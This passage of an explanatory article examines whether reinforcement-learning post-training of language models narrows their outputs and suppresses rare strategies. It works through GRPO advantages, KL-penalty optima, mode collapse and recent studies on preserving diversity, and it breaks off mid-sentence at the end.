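# Whether Training by Reward Suppresses Exploration and Attention to Anomalies in AI Systems

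## The question and how training by reward works

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by scoring its outputs. A person or a program assigns the scores, and the training algorithm changes the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Researchers used RL on board games and video games long before it became a standard late stage in building large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) date its first large-scale use on these models to InstructGPT in 2022, in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*.

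Training by reward has made models much better at mathematics and programming. But a system that learns to score well may lose whatever does not raise its score, and critics suspect that this includes original ideas and honest puzzlement. The physicist David Deutsch has argued on the critics' side, while Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, holds that there is no discovery without a reward. The criticism combines three claims that need separate evidence.

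Critics claim that training by reward penalises outputs without precedent. For example, a chatbot asked for short stories on two different themes may name the heroine Elara in both. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes such habits as a fingerprint, with Elara typical of Google's Gemma models and Elias of some others. On the critics' account, a name that no rater had met before would have scored worse.

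Another possibility is that reward discourages a system from working through a confusion it has noticed. Suppose a tenant pastes a lease into a chatbot and asks when the notice period starts, but two clauses give different dates. A careful reader would point out the conflict and try to work out which clause governs. A system rewarded for answering may pick one of the dates and move on.

The remaining claim concerns anomalies, which are observations that conflict with what the system's current beliefs predict. For example, a shopkeeper asks an AI system to add up a month's takings, and the list shows zero for one Saturday. The system gets the total right, and nobody asked about the Saturday. The zero might point to a broken till or a theft, but a system rewarded for the total gains nothing by mentioning it. Answering the tenant's question required solving the lease puzzle, whereas the system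 can add up the takings without explaining the zero, which makes the zero easier to pass over.

### From predicting text to earning rewards

Developers first collect text, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and train a model to predict each token from those before it. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. All later training is called post-training, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of its steps.

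First comes imitation: the model trains on example prompts with good answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. Then comes training on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. The usual formula turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

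P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A one-point lead thus corresponds to a 73% chance that raters prefer A. The language model is then trained with RL, using these scores as its reward. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

Mathematics and programming allow a simpler method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A checker compares the final answer with the known solution, or runs the code against tests, and returns a reward such as +1 or −1. This is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result and not on the steps that led to it.

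The two sources of reward treat unusual answers differently. A checker gives a solution that uses an untried method the same reward as the textbook one, provided the final answer is right. Yang and colleagues give the example of Move 37, an unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo, which they attribute to a reward that did not prescribe how to play. The drawback is that a right answer reached by bad reasoning also earns full marks. Checkers work only where answers can be right or wrong, so stories, essays and research ideas are mostly graded by a learned scorer.

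A learned scorer may well prefer familiar text, because the people whose ratings train it do. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), examined 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to find one answer more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability, meaning that it was more typical text. The scorers themselves show traces of something similar. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that the scores of every reward model it covers have a weak but statistically significant correlation with the writing styles of particular language models.

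There is also evidence on the other side. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through training, using the model from each stage both to write short stories and to judge between pairs of them. Post-training made the writing clearly more predictable. But when asked which story was better, no trained judge preferred the more predictable one even one percentage point more often than its base model did, although the data do not rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most. The test used only ten story prompts, and the judges were language models answering a question, which is similar to a reward model but not the same. Still, it shows that a preference for the familiar need not pass from writer to judge. The paper also reports that one judge, when asked which story was "more creative", preferred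 a story's own words in random order to the story itself 87% of the time.

### One training step

RLVR mostly uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The system being trained is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs for each input. A single training step works as follows.

The policy makes several attempts at the same problem, each drawn at random from its distribution. Researchers call a complete attempt a rollout. The checker scores each one. The algorithm then works out an advantage for each attempt, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

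advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Finally, the algorithm updates the model's parameters to make attempts with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Training usually also includes a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, typically the model before RL. This penalty keeps the policy from drifting into broken language, but it also keeps the policy close to the reference model's behavior.

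Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained models on 256 mathematics problems per step, with a group of five attempts at each problem, or 1,280 attempts in total. Suppose one attempt in a group is correct and scores +1, while the other four score −1. The mean score is −0.6, so the correct attempt is 1.6 above the mean and each wrong attempt is 0.4 below it. The standard deviation is 0.894 (dividing the sum of squared deviations by four, one less than the group size). The correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.6 / 0.894 = +1.79, and each wrong attempt gets −0.4 / 0.894 = −0.45. The five advantages sum to zero.

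| Correct attempts out of five | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.79 | −0.45 |
| 2 | +1.10 | −0.73 |
| 3 | +0.73 | −1.10 |
| 4 | +0.45 | −1.79 |
| 5 | 0 | – |

In the top and bottom rows, every attempt has the same score, so each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group contributes nothing to learning, whether the problem was too hard or too easy. Five failed attempts may include four dull mistakes and one promising idea, but all five get the same reward.

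The rows in between show that the formula favours unusual answers more than the critics' claim suggests. A lone success gets four times the advantage of a success in a group where four attempts succeeded, so an odd approach that works where the usual ones fail is strongly favoured. But the formula gives no extra credit for an unusual method itself. If a familiar solution and a strange one are both correct in the same group, their advantages are identical. The algorithm also applies one advantage to every token of an attempt, as Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Evolution Reasoner*. A good new idea followed by an arithmetic slip is therefore discouraged along with the slip.

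### Exploration and its measures

RL textbooks introduce exploration with a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Suppose a player has pulled machine A a hundred times and won a coin on half of the pulls. She has tried machine B twice and won nothing. B actually pays a coin on 70% of pulls, but two losses in a row still have a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If she now always pulls the arm with the better record, she will never try B again, and she won't discover that she is winning a fifth of a coin less per pull, on average, than she would on B. Using what has worked best so far is exploitation. Exploration means trying actions whose value is uncertain in order to learn from them, which here means going back to B despite its worse record.

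Language models face a version of her problem. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) explains that training a model to write answers amounts to a contextual bandit when the reward comes only at the end. The prompt is the situation, and each complete answer is an arm. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, like that of Meta's Llama 3, allows about two quadrillion answers of just three tokens. Nearly all are nonsense, and no training run could try more than a tiny fraction of them. The policy chooses arms mainly by sampling at random from its own probabilities, so how much it explores depends largely on how spread out those probabilities are.

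Entropy is the usual measure of that spread. For outputs with probabilities p, it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

in bits. A policy that picks each whole number from 1 to 10 equally often has an entropy of 3.32 bits, and one that always picks the same number has an entropy of zero. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-4o, asking it 200 times for a random integer in that range. It returned 7 in 97% of the calls. Even if the other nine numbers shared the remaining 3% evenly, that is an entropy of only 0.29 bits.

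This is an example of mode collapse, in which probability concentrates on one or a few outputs although others are equally good. When the range was 1 to 100, the most common answer was 42, given in 78% of calls. With an instruction to avoid 42, the most common answer became 37. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling*, five requests for a joke about coffee all return the same pun on "mugged". *PRISM* (2026) describes how mode collapse also hinders RL, because a collapsed policy keeps sampling the same few solutions. This makes rare but better solutions harder to find and leaves little to compare by reward.

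Reward may not be the cause of every such case. Jang and colleagues found the same failure in a Mistral model whose published training recipe includes imitation but no RLHF, and even the base models they tried were unreliable at drawing random values. Collapse is not inevitable either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some data, vary more than the human material they are supposed to match.

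For problems with a right answer there is another measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a single attempt succeeds with probability p = 5%, pass@20 is 64%. By the same formula, a group of five attempts at that problem contains no success for training to reward 77% of the time.

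Pass@k helps distinguish how reliably a model solves problems from how many it can solve at all. One model might always solve half the problems in a test and never solve the rest, while another solves every problem on half its attempts. Both score 50% with one attempt per problem. With twenty attempts per problem, the first still scores 50%, and the second almost 100%. Training could turn the second model into the first without changing the single-attempt score.

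### Variety, persistence and anomalies

All of these measures concern variety or success, and variety can mean different wording or different strategies. A model might add the numbers from 1 to 100 in twenty different phrasings but pair them off in the same way every time. Its entropy would look healthy even though it used only one strategy. Yang and colleagues argue that the field's exploration methods generally have this problem because most of them act on individual tokens, so a model can produce many versions of a solution that all follow the same plan.

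Persistence under doubt is a separate property, and it can increase even when the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Zhu and colleagues trained models this way and counted the words and phrases with which a model checks or revises itself, such as "wait" and "let me verify". For an 8-billion-parameter model with its separate thinking mode switched off, the average rose from 1.3 to 13.0 per answer, while accuracy on competition problems rose from 17% to 43%. The researchers attribute much of the gain to habits the model already had in its thinking mode, where it used 120 or more such phrases per answer. Outcome reward can therefore bring out rechecking, at least where rechecking leads to an answer that a checker accepts. The tenant's lease may have no such answer, in which case the useful response might be to leave the question open.

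None of these behaviors guarantees that a model will attend to anomalies. A model could phrase its report to the shopkeeper in many ways, know several methods of addition, and double-check the sum each time, yet never mention the Saturday anomaly. To test for attention to anomalies, an experimenter would have to plant something odd in the material, then check whether the system remarks on it and whether the oddity changes what the system does next.

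## Why maximising reward can favour a few familiar answers

Suppose a checker accepts any integer whose square is 5,329, so 73 and −73 are both correct. A model earns the full reward every time whether it always answers 73, always answers −73, or picks between them at random. Even if training worked perfectly, all three policies would score equally well.

The simplest objective in RL is expected reward, the average reward over the policy's own outputs:

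expected reward = Σ π(y) R(y)

Here π(y) is the probability of output y under the policy, and R(y) is its reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) considers the case where R(y) is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. Any π that produces only correct outputs then earns the maximum expected reward of 1, however varied those outputs are.

When rewards are graded and one output scores higher than all the others, expected reward is highest if the policy gives that output every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) made this point early, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and named the result distribution collapse. They distinguished it from poor exploration, since a system that sampled every possible text equally often during training would still earn the most reward by always producing the highest-scoring one. A perfect measure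 of human preferences would not prevent the collapse either. If everyone agreed on the best joke about coffee, the reward would favour telling only that joke, even though people would not want a chatbot that did so.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to keep a model's whole distribution of outputs, though they grant there is a case that a translator needs only one good translation. The distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and the model's single most probable output is often poor.

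### The best policy under a KL penalty

The usual remedy is the KL penalty. With β for its strength and π_ref for the reference model, the objective becomes

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The best policy follows in two steps. Merging the two sums gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β)) ]

The quantity π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β) is not yet a probability, because its values do not sum to one. Dividing it by its total, Z, turns it into a proper distribution:

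π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β) / Z

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π*(y))

The first term does not depend on the policy. The last sum is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy. Korbak and colleagues interpret π* as the result of Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Z is the same for every output, so it cancels when one compares two outputs A and B:

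π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × e^((R(A) − R(B))/β)

Suppose the reference model answers 73 in 10% of attempts and −73 in 0.1%, and is wrong the rest of the time. The two correct answers earn equal rewards, so the exponential is 1 and the ratio between them stays at 100 to 1 at every value of β. A weaker penalty removes more of the wrong answers but doesn't change this ratio. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out. In the example, this filtered model gives 73 in 99% of attempts and −73 in 1%.

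This result only partly supports the critics. The objective raises the probability of the unfamiliar correct answer about tenfold rather than penalising it. But it raises the probability of the familiar answer, 73, by the same factor, so a user who asks once will almost certainly see 73.

Now suppose a reward model gives 0.8 to a story about Elara and 0.7 to one about Wanda, and the reference model was equally likely to write either. With β = 0.01, the exponential is e^10, so the Elara story becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes β = 0.001 as a common setting, which makes the factor e^100, a number with 44 digits. A reward difference of 0.1 does not justify such odds. If the reward model scores typical text even slightly higher, the formula magnifies that difference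 too.

Maximising reward can also favour an unfamiliar answer. If −73 earned 0.1 more than 73, then at β = 0.01 it would go from being 100 times less likely than 73 to being 220 times more likely. The two become equally likely when −73 leads by 0.01 × log 100, or about 0.046. Training therefore makes a clearly better unusual answer much more likely, and the problem arises only for unusual answers that are about as good as the familiar ones.

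An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability, narrows the gap between equally good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues derive that, with a KL penalty of strength β and an entropy bonus of strength η, the optimal policy depends on the reference probabilities raised to the power β/(β + η). If β and η are equal, the exponent is one half, and the ratio of the probability of 73 to that of −73 falls from 100 to 10. But the bonus also flattens the probabilities of wrong outputs, which are far more numerous.

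### Why training can narrow further than the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues also tested the equal-reward case on a real model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from Alibaba, to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both, and repeated this over a range of values of β. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended with the model giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The formula predicts that the base model's odds should stay the same, so unless those odds were already extreme, training made the model favour one answer much more strongly than the optimum would.

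One explanation, from Dymetman, is that the network may be unable to represent the filtered model's distribution, whereas almost any network can learn to repeat a single correct answer. When β is small, accuracy outweighs everything else in the objective, so a network that cannot be both accurate and varied does best by giving up variety.

The effect appears in a toy model whose outputs are sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. Dymetman restricted the policy so that its choice of the last symbol depends only on the middle one, which makes repeating one symbol throughout the safest strategy. At β = 0.2, the best policy that the optimisation found put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model would have given the six correct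 sequences other than 000, 111 and 222 a combined probability of about 49%.

The restriction is artificial, since a real language model can look back at everything it has written. But Dymetman found that collapse at small β also occurred with a policy that could represent the filtered model exactly. In that case, the collapse was caused by the path training took, and starting from a solution for a moderate β reduced it substantially. Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction about language models, not a proof.

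These small values of β are typical. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers now tend to use a small fixed β, and many RLVR recipes have no KL term at all. By Dymetman's formulas, if a base model is right 10% of the time, β only has to fall to about 0.23 for the best policy to be right 90% of the time. Lowering it much further gains only the last few points of accuracy, where the pressure against variety is greatest.

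Without a KL term, the path of training matters more, because nothing in the objective distinguishes one set of correct answers from another. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse that path for a simple policy with one adjustable number per outcome. Under gradient ascent on expected reward, the probabilities of two outcomes A and B change as follows:

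rate of change of log(p_A / p_B) = p_A a_A − p_B a_B

Here a is the advantage, which in this analysis is the outcome's reward minus the policy's average reward. Two equally good answers have the same advantage, but it is multiplied by each answer's probability, so the more probable answer gets the larger update.

In the running example, the average reward at the start is 0.101, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.899. The push is 0.0899 for 73 and only 0.0009 for −73. If the wrong attempts are spread over many different numbers, the equation implies that by the time 73 reaches 90%, the ratio of their probabilities has grown from 100 to 1 to about 8,000 to 1, and −73 has fallen from 0.1% to about 0.011%. −73 ends up less likely even though its advantage was positive throughout, because probabilities must sum to one and 73 grew so much faster.

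Sinha and colleagues illustrate this with a grid on which a system can reach either of two equally rewarded endpoints. There are 35 paths to one and 7 to the other. A system trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both endpoints early in training, but by the end nearly all its attempts led to the one with more paths.

The paper concludes that collapse is inevitable and that the probability ratio grows exponentially, whatever the exploration strategy or regularisation. Its equation doesn't support a claim that strong. For equally good answers, the advantage shrinks towards zero as wrong answers disappear, so the ratio grows ever more slowly. A policy that gave only correct answers would have no advantages to learn from. Adding a KL penalty also changes the objective to one whose optimum keeps the ratio finite. The paper's abstract states a different rule, in which the log-ratio changes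 in proportion to the difference in rewards, and under that rule equally good answers would keep their original odds. The equation does establish a rich-get-richer effect among equally good answers while the policy is still making mistakes, which is when most of the learning happens.

### Changing the direction of the penalty

KL divergence is not symmetric. The standard penalty, called reverse KL, averages over the policy's own outputs, and so costs little when the policy abandons something the reference model used to do. Forward KL averages over the reference model's outputs:

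Σ π_ref(y) log(π_ref(y) / π(y))

Forward KL becomes very large if the policy almost never produces an output that the reference model produces often, so many researchers expect it to preserve variety.

GX-Chen and colleagues show that swapping one for the other is no cure by itself. With a forward penalty, the best policy is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Two answers with equal rewards have the same denominator, so 73 still leads −73 by 100 to 1. The common intuition, they argue, comes from cases where the distribution is too simple to fit its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps. A sufficiently flexible policy can match a target with many peaks under either divergence.

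*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless reports clear gains from forward KL, but its method also changes which problems carry the penalty. Before training, the base model answers each problem eight times. For Llama models, a problem joins a rehearsal set if at least six of those answers are right and one further sample is also correct. Training on that set uses only the forward divergence, which keeps the model producing the kind of answer the base model gave. Training on the remaining, harder problems uses the reward without a penalty.

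Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to write database queries. Bird tests the same kind of query as the training data, Spider is a different collection of queries, and the mathematics tests are unrelated to the training. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, 8–64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
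| GRPO without a KL penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL with rehearsal | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

On Bird, the two KL methods perform almost equally well. Rehearsal helps on material unlike the training data, where the model would otherwise forget what it knew. Given 16 attempts at database queries, even the rehearsed model solves fewer problems than the starting model.

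Li and colleagues also tried a variant that rehearsed on the whole training set, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL. Its pass@16 on Bird was 76.6%, slightly above the starting model's, but its single-attempt score dropped to 57.4%, below plain GRPO's.

These gains are compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' result. Rehearsal preserves answers that the base model already gave, in roughly the same proportions, so if those answers included 73 a hundred times as often as −73, the rehearsal set would too. The direction of the divergence may also matter more in practice than in theory, because Dymetman's argument concerns networks that cannot match their target. For that reason, he recommends forward KL measured from the filtered model instead of the unfiltered reference.

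*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) combines the standard KL penalty with an entropy bonus and discusses the pair as a way to avoid mode collapse. The formula for π* partly supports this, because the exponential is never zero and so every output that was possible under the reference model remains possible. But an output can be possible and still too unlikely ever to appear in practice, as the Wanda story is at odds of e^100 to 1 against.

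### Two ways to repair the objective

GX-Chen and colleagues use the probability ratio to work out how much extra reward an unfamiliar answer needs. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), first sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the good answers in a batch, it takes the one with the highest probability under the reference model as an anchor, z. Every other good answer y then receives

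adjusted reward = R(z) + β (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

In the running example, the anchor is 73. With β = 0.01, the answer −73 gets an extra reward of 0.01 × log 100 = 0.046, which is exactly enough for the best policy to give both answers equally often. Wrong answers keep their original reward.

When the task was to produce 1 or 2, many MARA runs learned to give each answer nearly equally often, with no loss of accuracy. The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on ordinary chat requests, using a reward model to score the answers, and counted how many distinct answers it gave in ten attempts. The average was 4.0 both before training and after GRPO. MARA raised it to 4.1 with reverse KL and 4.6 with forward KL. The standard errors are about 0.25, so only the forward version shows a noticeable gain. MARA also improved the score from a second reward model that was not used in training, but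 it did no better than GRPO on a measure of how far the answers differed in meaning.

In a drug design test, MARA found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for an established method, REINVENT. But MARA's molecules fell into fewer structurally distinct groups, 59 compared to 67. MARA's bonus depends only on how improbable an answer was, which can be due to its wording as easily as its idea.

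Sinha and colleagues instead remove the factor that makes training reinforce common answers more strongly. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, which they estimate from its frequency in the group of attempts. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts answer 73, two answer −73 and two are wrong. Each 73 receives a reward of 1 / 0.75 = 1.33, and each −73 receives 1 / 0.125 = 8. In theory, training then settles where every outcome's probability is proportional to its original reward, so equally good answers become equally common.

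They tested it with the small model Gemma-3 4B on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which several hypotheses fit the same observations. The score is the share of valid hypotheses that the model finds over many samples.

| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams that fit the results of interventions | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Block structures that match a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
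| Logical expressions that match inputs and outputs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are much larger than MARA's, but the tasks suit the method well. A program can tell when two four-node causal diagrams are the same, so it can count how often each one occurs. The results also depend heavily on the settings. On the causal task, groups of four attempts recovered only 17.6% of the hypotheses, hardly more than GRPO. Groups of 32 recovered between 25.6% and 35.3%, depending on the lower limit the researchers set for the estimated probabilities.

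The correction is harder to apply to essays and long proofs, because hardly any two are identical. If all 16 attempts in a group count as different outcomes, each has a frequency of 1/16, so every reward grows by the same factor and the correction no longer favours rare answers. Someone would have to decide which essays make the same argument before the method could favour the rarer argument. Both repairs also act only on answers that appear during training. In a group of 16 attempts, an answer with a probability of 0.1% is absent more than 98% of the time.

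## What happens to ideas a model rarely tries

A training step can reward only the attempts the model made. If an unusual strategy succeeds in 0.1% of attempts, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing a success. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Guided-RLVR*, note that this chance never exceeds the group size times the strategy's probability. Some training set-ups also discard the least probable tokens before sampling, so a strategy that opens with an unusual word may have no chance of appearing.

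The other 62 groups still change the model. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, work out how often a group teaches the model something while missing a rare correct answer. If the model is right with probability μ, gives the rare correct answer with probability τ, and makes N attempts, that chance is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The first term is the chance that the rare answer is absent. The other two remove groups in which every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong, since those produce no advantages. For the model that starts by answering 73 in 10% of attempts and −73 in 0.1%, both correct, the formula gives 80% with groups of 16. So for every group that rewards −73, about 50 groups that don't contain it change the model.

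Training on those groups makes 73 more likely and −73 less likely. Once the probability of −73 has fallen to 0.011%, as in the earlier example, it appears in only about one group in 560. But training doesn't always make untried answers less likely. In Plyusov and colleagues' equations for a simplified policy, the effect can reverse when wrong answers score −1 and the sampled wrong answers hold more probability than the sampled right ones. Untried answers then become slightly more likely if the model favors a wrong answer, but less likely if it favors a right one.

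### A key that stops working

Whether a rare strategy can recover depends on what training does with its few successes. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this in a text game where they could set the rarity. A locked chest blocks the way out of a room, and a key and a hammer lie beside it. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed attempt produces the message "nothing" either way, so the player cannot tell bad luck from a changed lock.

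Bayes' rule gives the right belief. If the lock has changed in a share ν of games, then after k failures of the key the probability of a changed lock is

belief = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k)

With ν = 5%, the belief is 5% before any attempt, 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. When only one attempt remains, using the key wins with probability 0.8 × (1 − belief), and using the hammer wins with probability equal to the belief. These are equal when the belief is 0.8 / 1.8, or about 0.44. An ideal player therefore tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

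The researchers generated 9 million games with a scripted Bayesian player and trained small language models from scratch on them. Most of the models had 10.7 million parameters. After two failures, the scripted player switches to the hammer 57% of the time, in line with its belief. The base models copied this behavior closely. The researchers then trained them with a form of GRPO without a KL penalty, giving a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a step limit and 0 otherwise.

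The key earns most of the rewards in this game, so one might expect RL to make a model keep choosing it. The table gives the probability that a model chose the hammer instead.

| Situation | Correct belief that the lock has changed | Hammer before RL | Hammer after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock changes in 5% of games, one failure | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| Lock changes in 5% of games, two failures | 57% | 56% | 77% |
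| Lock changes in 30% of games, one failure | 68% | 67% | 84% |

RL moved all of these decisions toward the better bet, whether that was the key or the hammer. On new problems, it closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the base models and the best possible player. But how often the models chose each option no longer matched the correct probabilities. Before RL, an observer could estimate how likely it was that the lock had changed from how often the model chose the hammer. RL rewarded good choices and gave no incentive to preserve that information.

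In all these games the base model tried the hammer fairly often. To make the idea rare, the researchers mixed in a second scripted player who keeps trying the key until it has failed four times. As this player's share of the games rose, switches after two failures fell from 1 in 23 decisions in the training data to 1 in 23,000. At each of seven levels of rarity, the researchers ran RL on ten base models, with groups of 4, 16 or 64 attempts.

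When the base models tried the hammer 1 time in 23, 21 of 30 runs learned to switch to it, but when they tried it 1 time in 232 or less often, none of 90 runs did. RL also cut the small probability that the base models gave the hammer by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding the key.

The game had 39 such pairs of obstacle and usual tool, including an ice wall and the torch that melts it, and the researchers tested the models on nine of them. In 138 of the 210 runs, the model learned to switch for none of the nine. In 53 it learned to switch for all nine, and in only 19 for some of them. In one successful run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during RL, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The model had learned a general habit of trying the other tool after failures, and it could extend that habit to an untried case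 because it had succeeded elsewhere.

### Counting the groups that succeed

Runs with identical settings could end on opposite sides. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that one number, computed before training, predicts the odds. For each problem in the run, let q be the base model's chance of switching in time and winning in a single attempt. Then

expected successful groups = Σ [1 − (1 − q)^N]

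where the sum covers every group of N attempts in the run. Across 400 runs, an expected count of about 10 gave one chance in ten of learning the switch, 35 gave even odds, and 80 gave nine chances in ten.

The number of successful attempts predicts whether a run learns the switch much less well than the number of groups with at least one success, since a second success in the same group adds little. Groups of 256 attempts at 400 problems use the same budget as groups of 4 at 25,600 problems. When the switch was most common, only 1 of 10 runs with the large groups learned it, compared with 9 of 10 with the small ones. If the lock changes in 5% of games, only about 20 of 400 problems have a changed lock, so at most about 20 groups can reward the hammer, however many attempts each contains. When training went through the same 400 problems eight times, all 10 runs learned the switch, because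 each repetition forms a new group.

The count also explains the 90 failures, which came from too few chances to discover the switch. With the switch at 1 in 232, the researchers raised the budget to four or eight times its original size, and 15 of 20 runs learned it, close to the predicted 15.1. For a switch ten times rarer, the count predicts that a run would need about 40 times the original budget to have an even chance of learning it. Splitting one budget into eight restarts from the base model reduced successes from 9 in 10 to 3 in 10.

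The threshold of 35 is specific to this game and this training recipe. Adding a strong KL penalty, or dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation as standard GRPO does, raised the number of successful groups needed by about half. A lower learning rate doubled or tripled it. In all 13 recipes, though, counting groups predicted the outcome better than counting attempts or distinct problems.

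The larger uncertainty is whether these results carry over to models people use. The game's language has 108 words, the biggest model has 85 million parameters, and the only conflict is between a familiar tool and its alternative. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues ran a preliminary test on OLMo-3-7B, an open model trained on ordinary text. After one failure, its final version switched tools 95% of the time where its prior for the usual tool was weak and 74% where it was strong. Post-training had made it more likely to switch after a failure. But it won only 60% of normal games, mostly because it gave replies that were not valid moves, so the researchers could not run RL on it or test the count.

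### How small samples remove good strategies

A strategy can disappear even if it wasn't rare at first. In theory, the best policy under a KL penalty preserves the original odds between two equally rewarded answers. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, show how chance changes these odds. Their toy policy chooses among 300 responses, 40 of which are correct and split evenly between two strategies with the same reward and starting probability. If a group happens to contain five attempts with the first strategy and three with the second, training reinforces the first more, which makes it more likely to lead in the next group too. The two strategies' probabilities drifted apart in groups of 8, 16 and 32, and generally further in the smaller ones.

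They also tested whether a strategy recovers once it is used, on average, in less than one attempt per group. In 92.4% of 900 runs, some of which began with unequal strategies, one strategy fell below that threshold within 1,000 steps. Only 2.6% of those strategies rose back above it in the next 200 steps. For a group of 32, the threshold corresponds to a probability of about 3%, which is not unusually low.

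Larger groups are not always better. Very small groups rarely contain both successes and failures, so they change the model slowly, while very large groups seldom miss anything. For 73 and −73, Plyusov and colleagues' formula peaks at about 95% with 44 attempts per group and falls to 37% with 1,000. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with five group sizes. The last column measures how much training reduced the log-probability of correct solutions that the base model rarely gave.

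| Attempts per group | Mathematics, one attempt | Mathematics, pass@256 | Loss on rare correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% | 0.44 |
| 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% | 0.68 |
| 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% | 0.66 |
| 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 0.52 |

Groups of eight attempts, a common choice, did the most damage. Plyusov and colleagues reduced the damage by multiplying each group's advantages by (1 − success rate)^γ, which gives less weight to groups in which most attempts succeed. With groups of eight, this raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3% and slightly raised single-attempt accuracy.

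Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, trace the collapse to two sources. The first is selection bias, in which a correct solution with a higher starting probability is more likely to be sampled and therefore reinforced. The second is reinforcement bias, in which the increase in a solution's probability is also proportional to its starting probability. Reinforcement bias alone leaves the odds between correct answers unchanged, so in their model the odds shift because some correct solutions are missing from the sample.

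Their remedy, differential smoothing, changes the reward of correct attempts to

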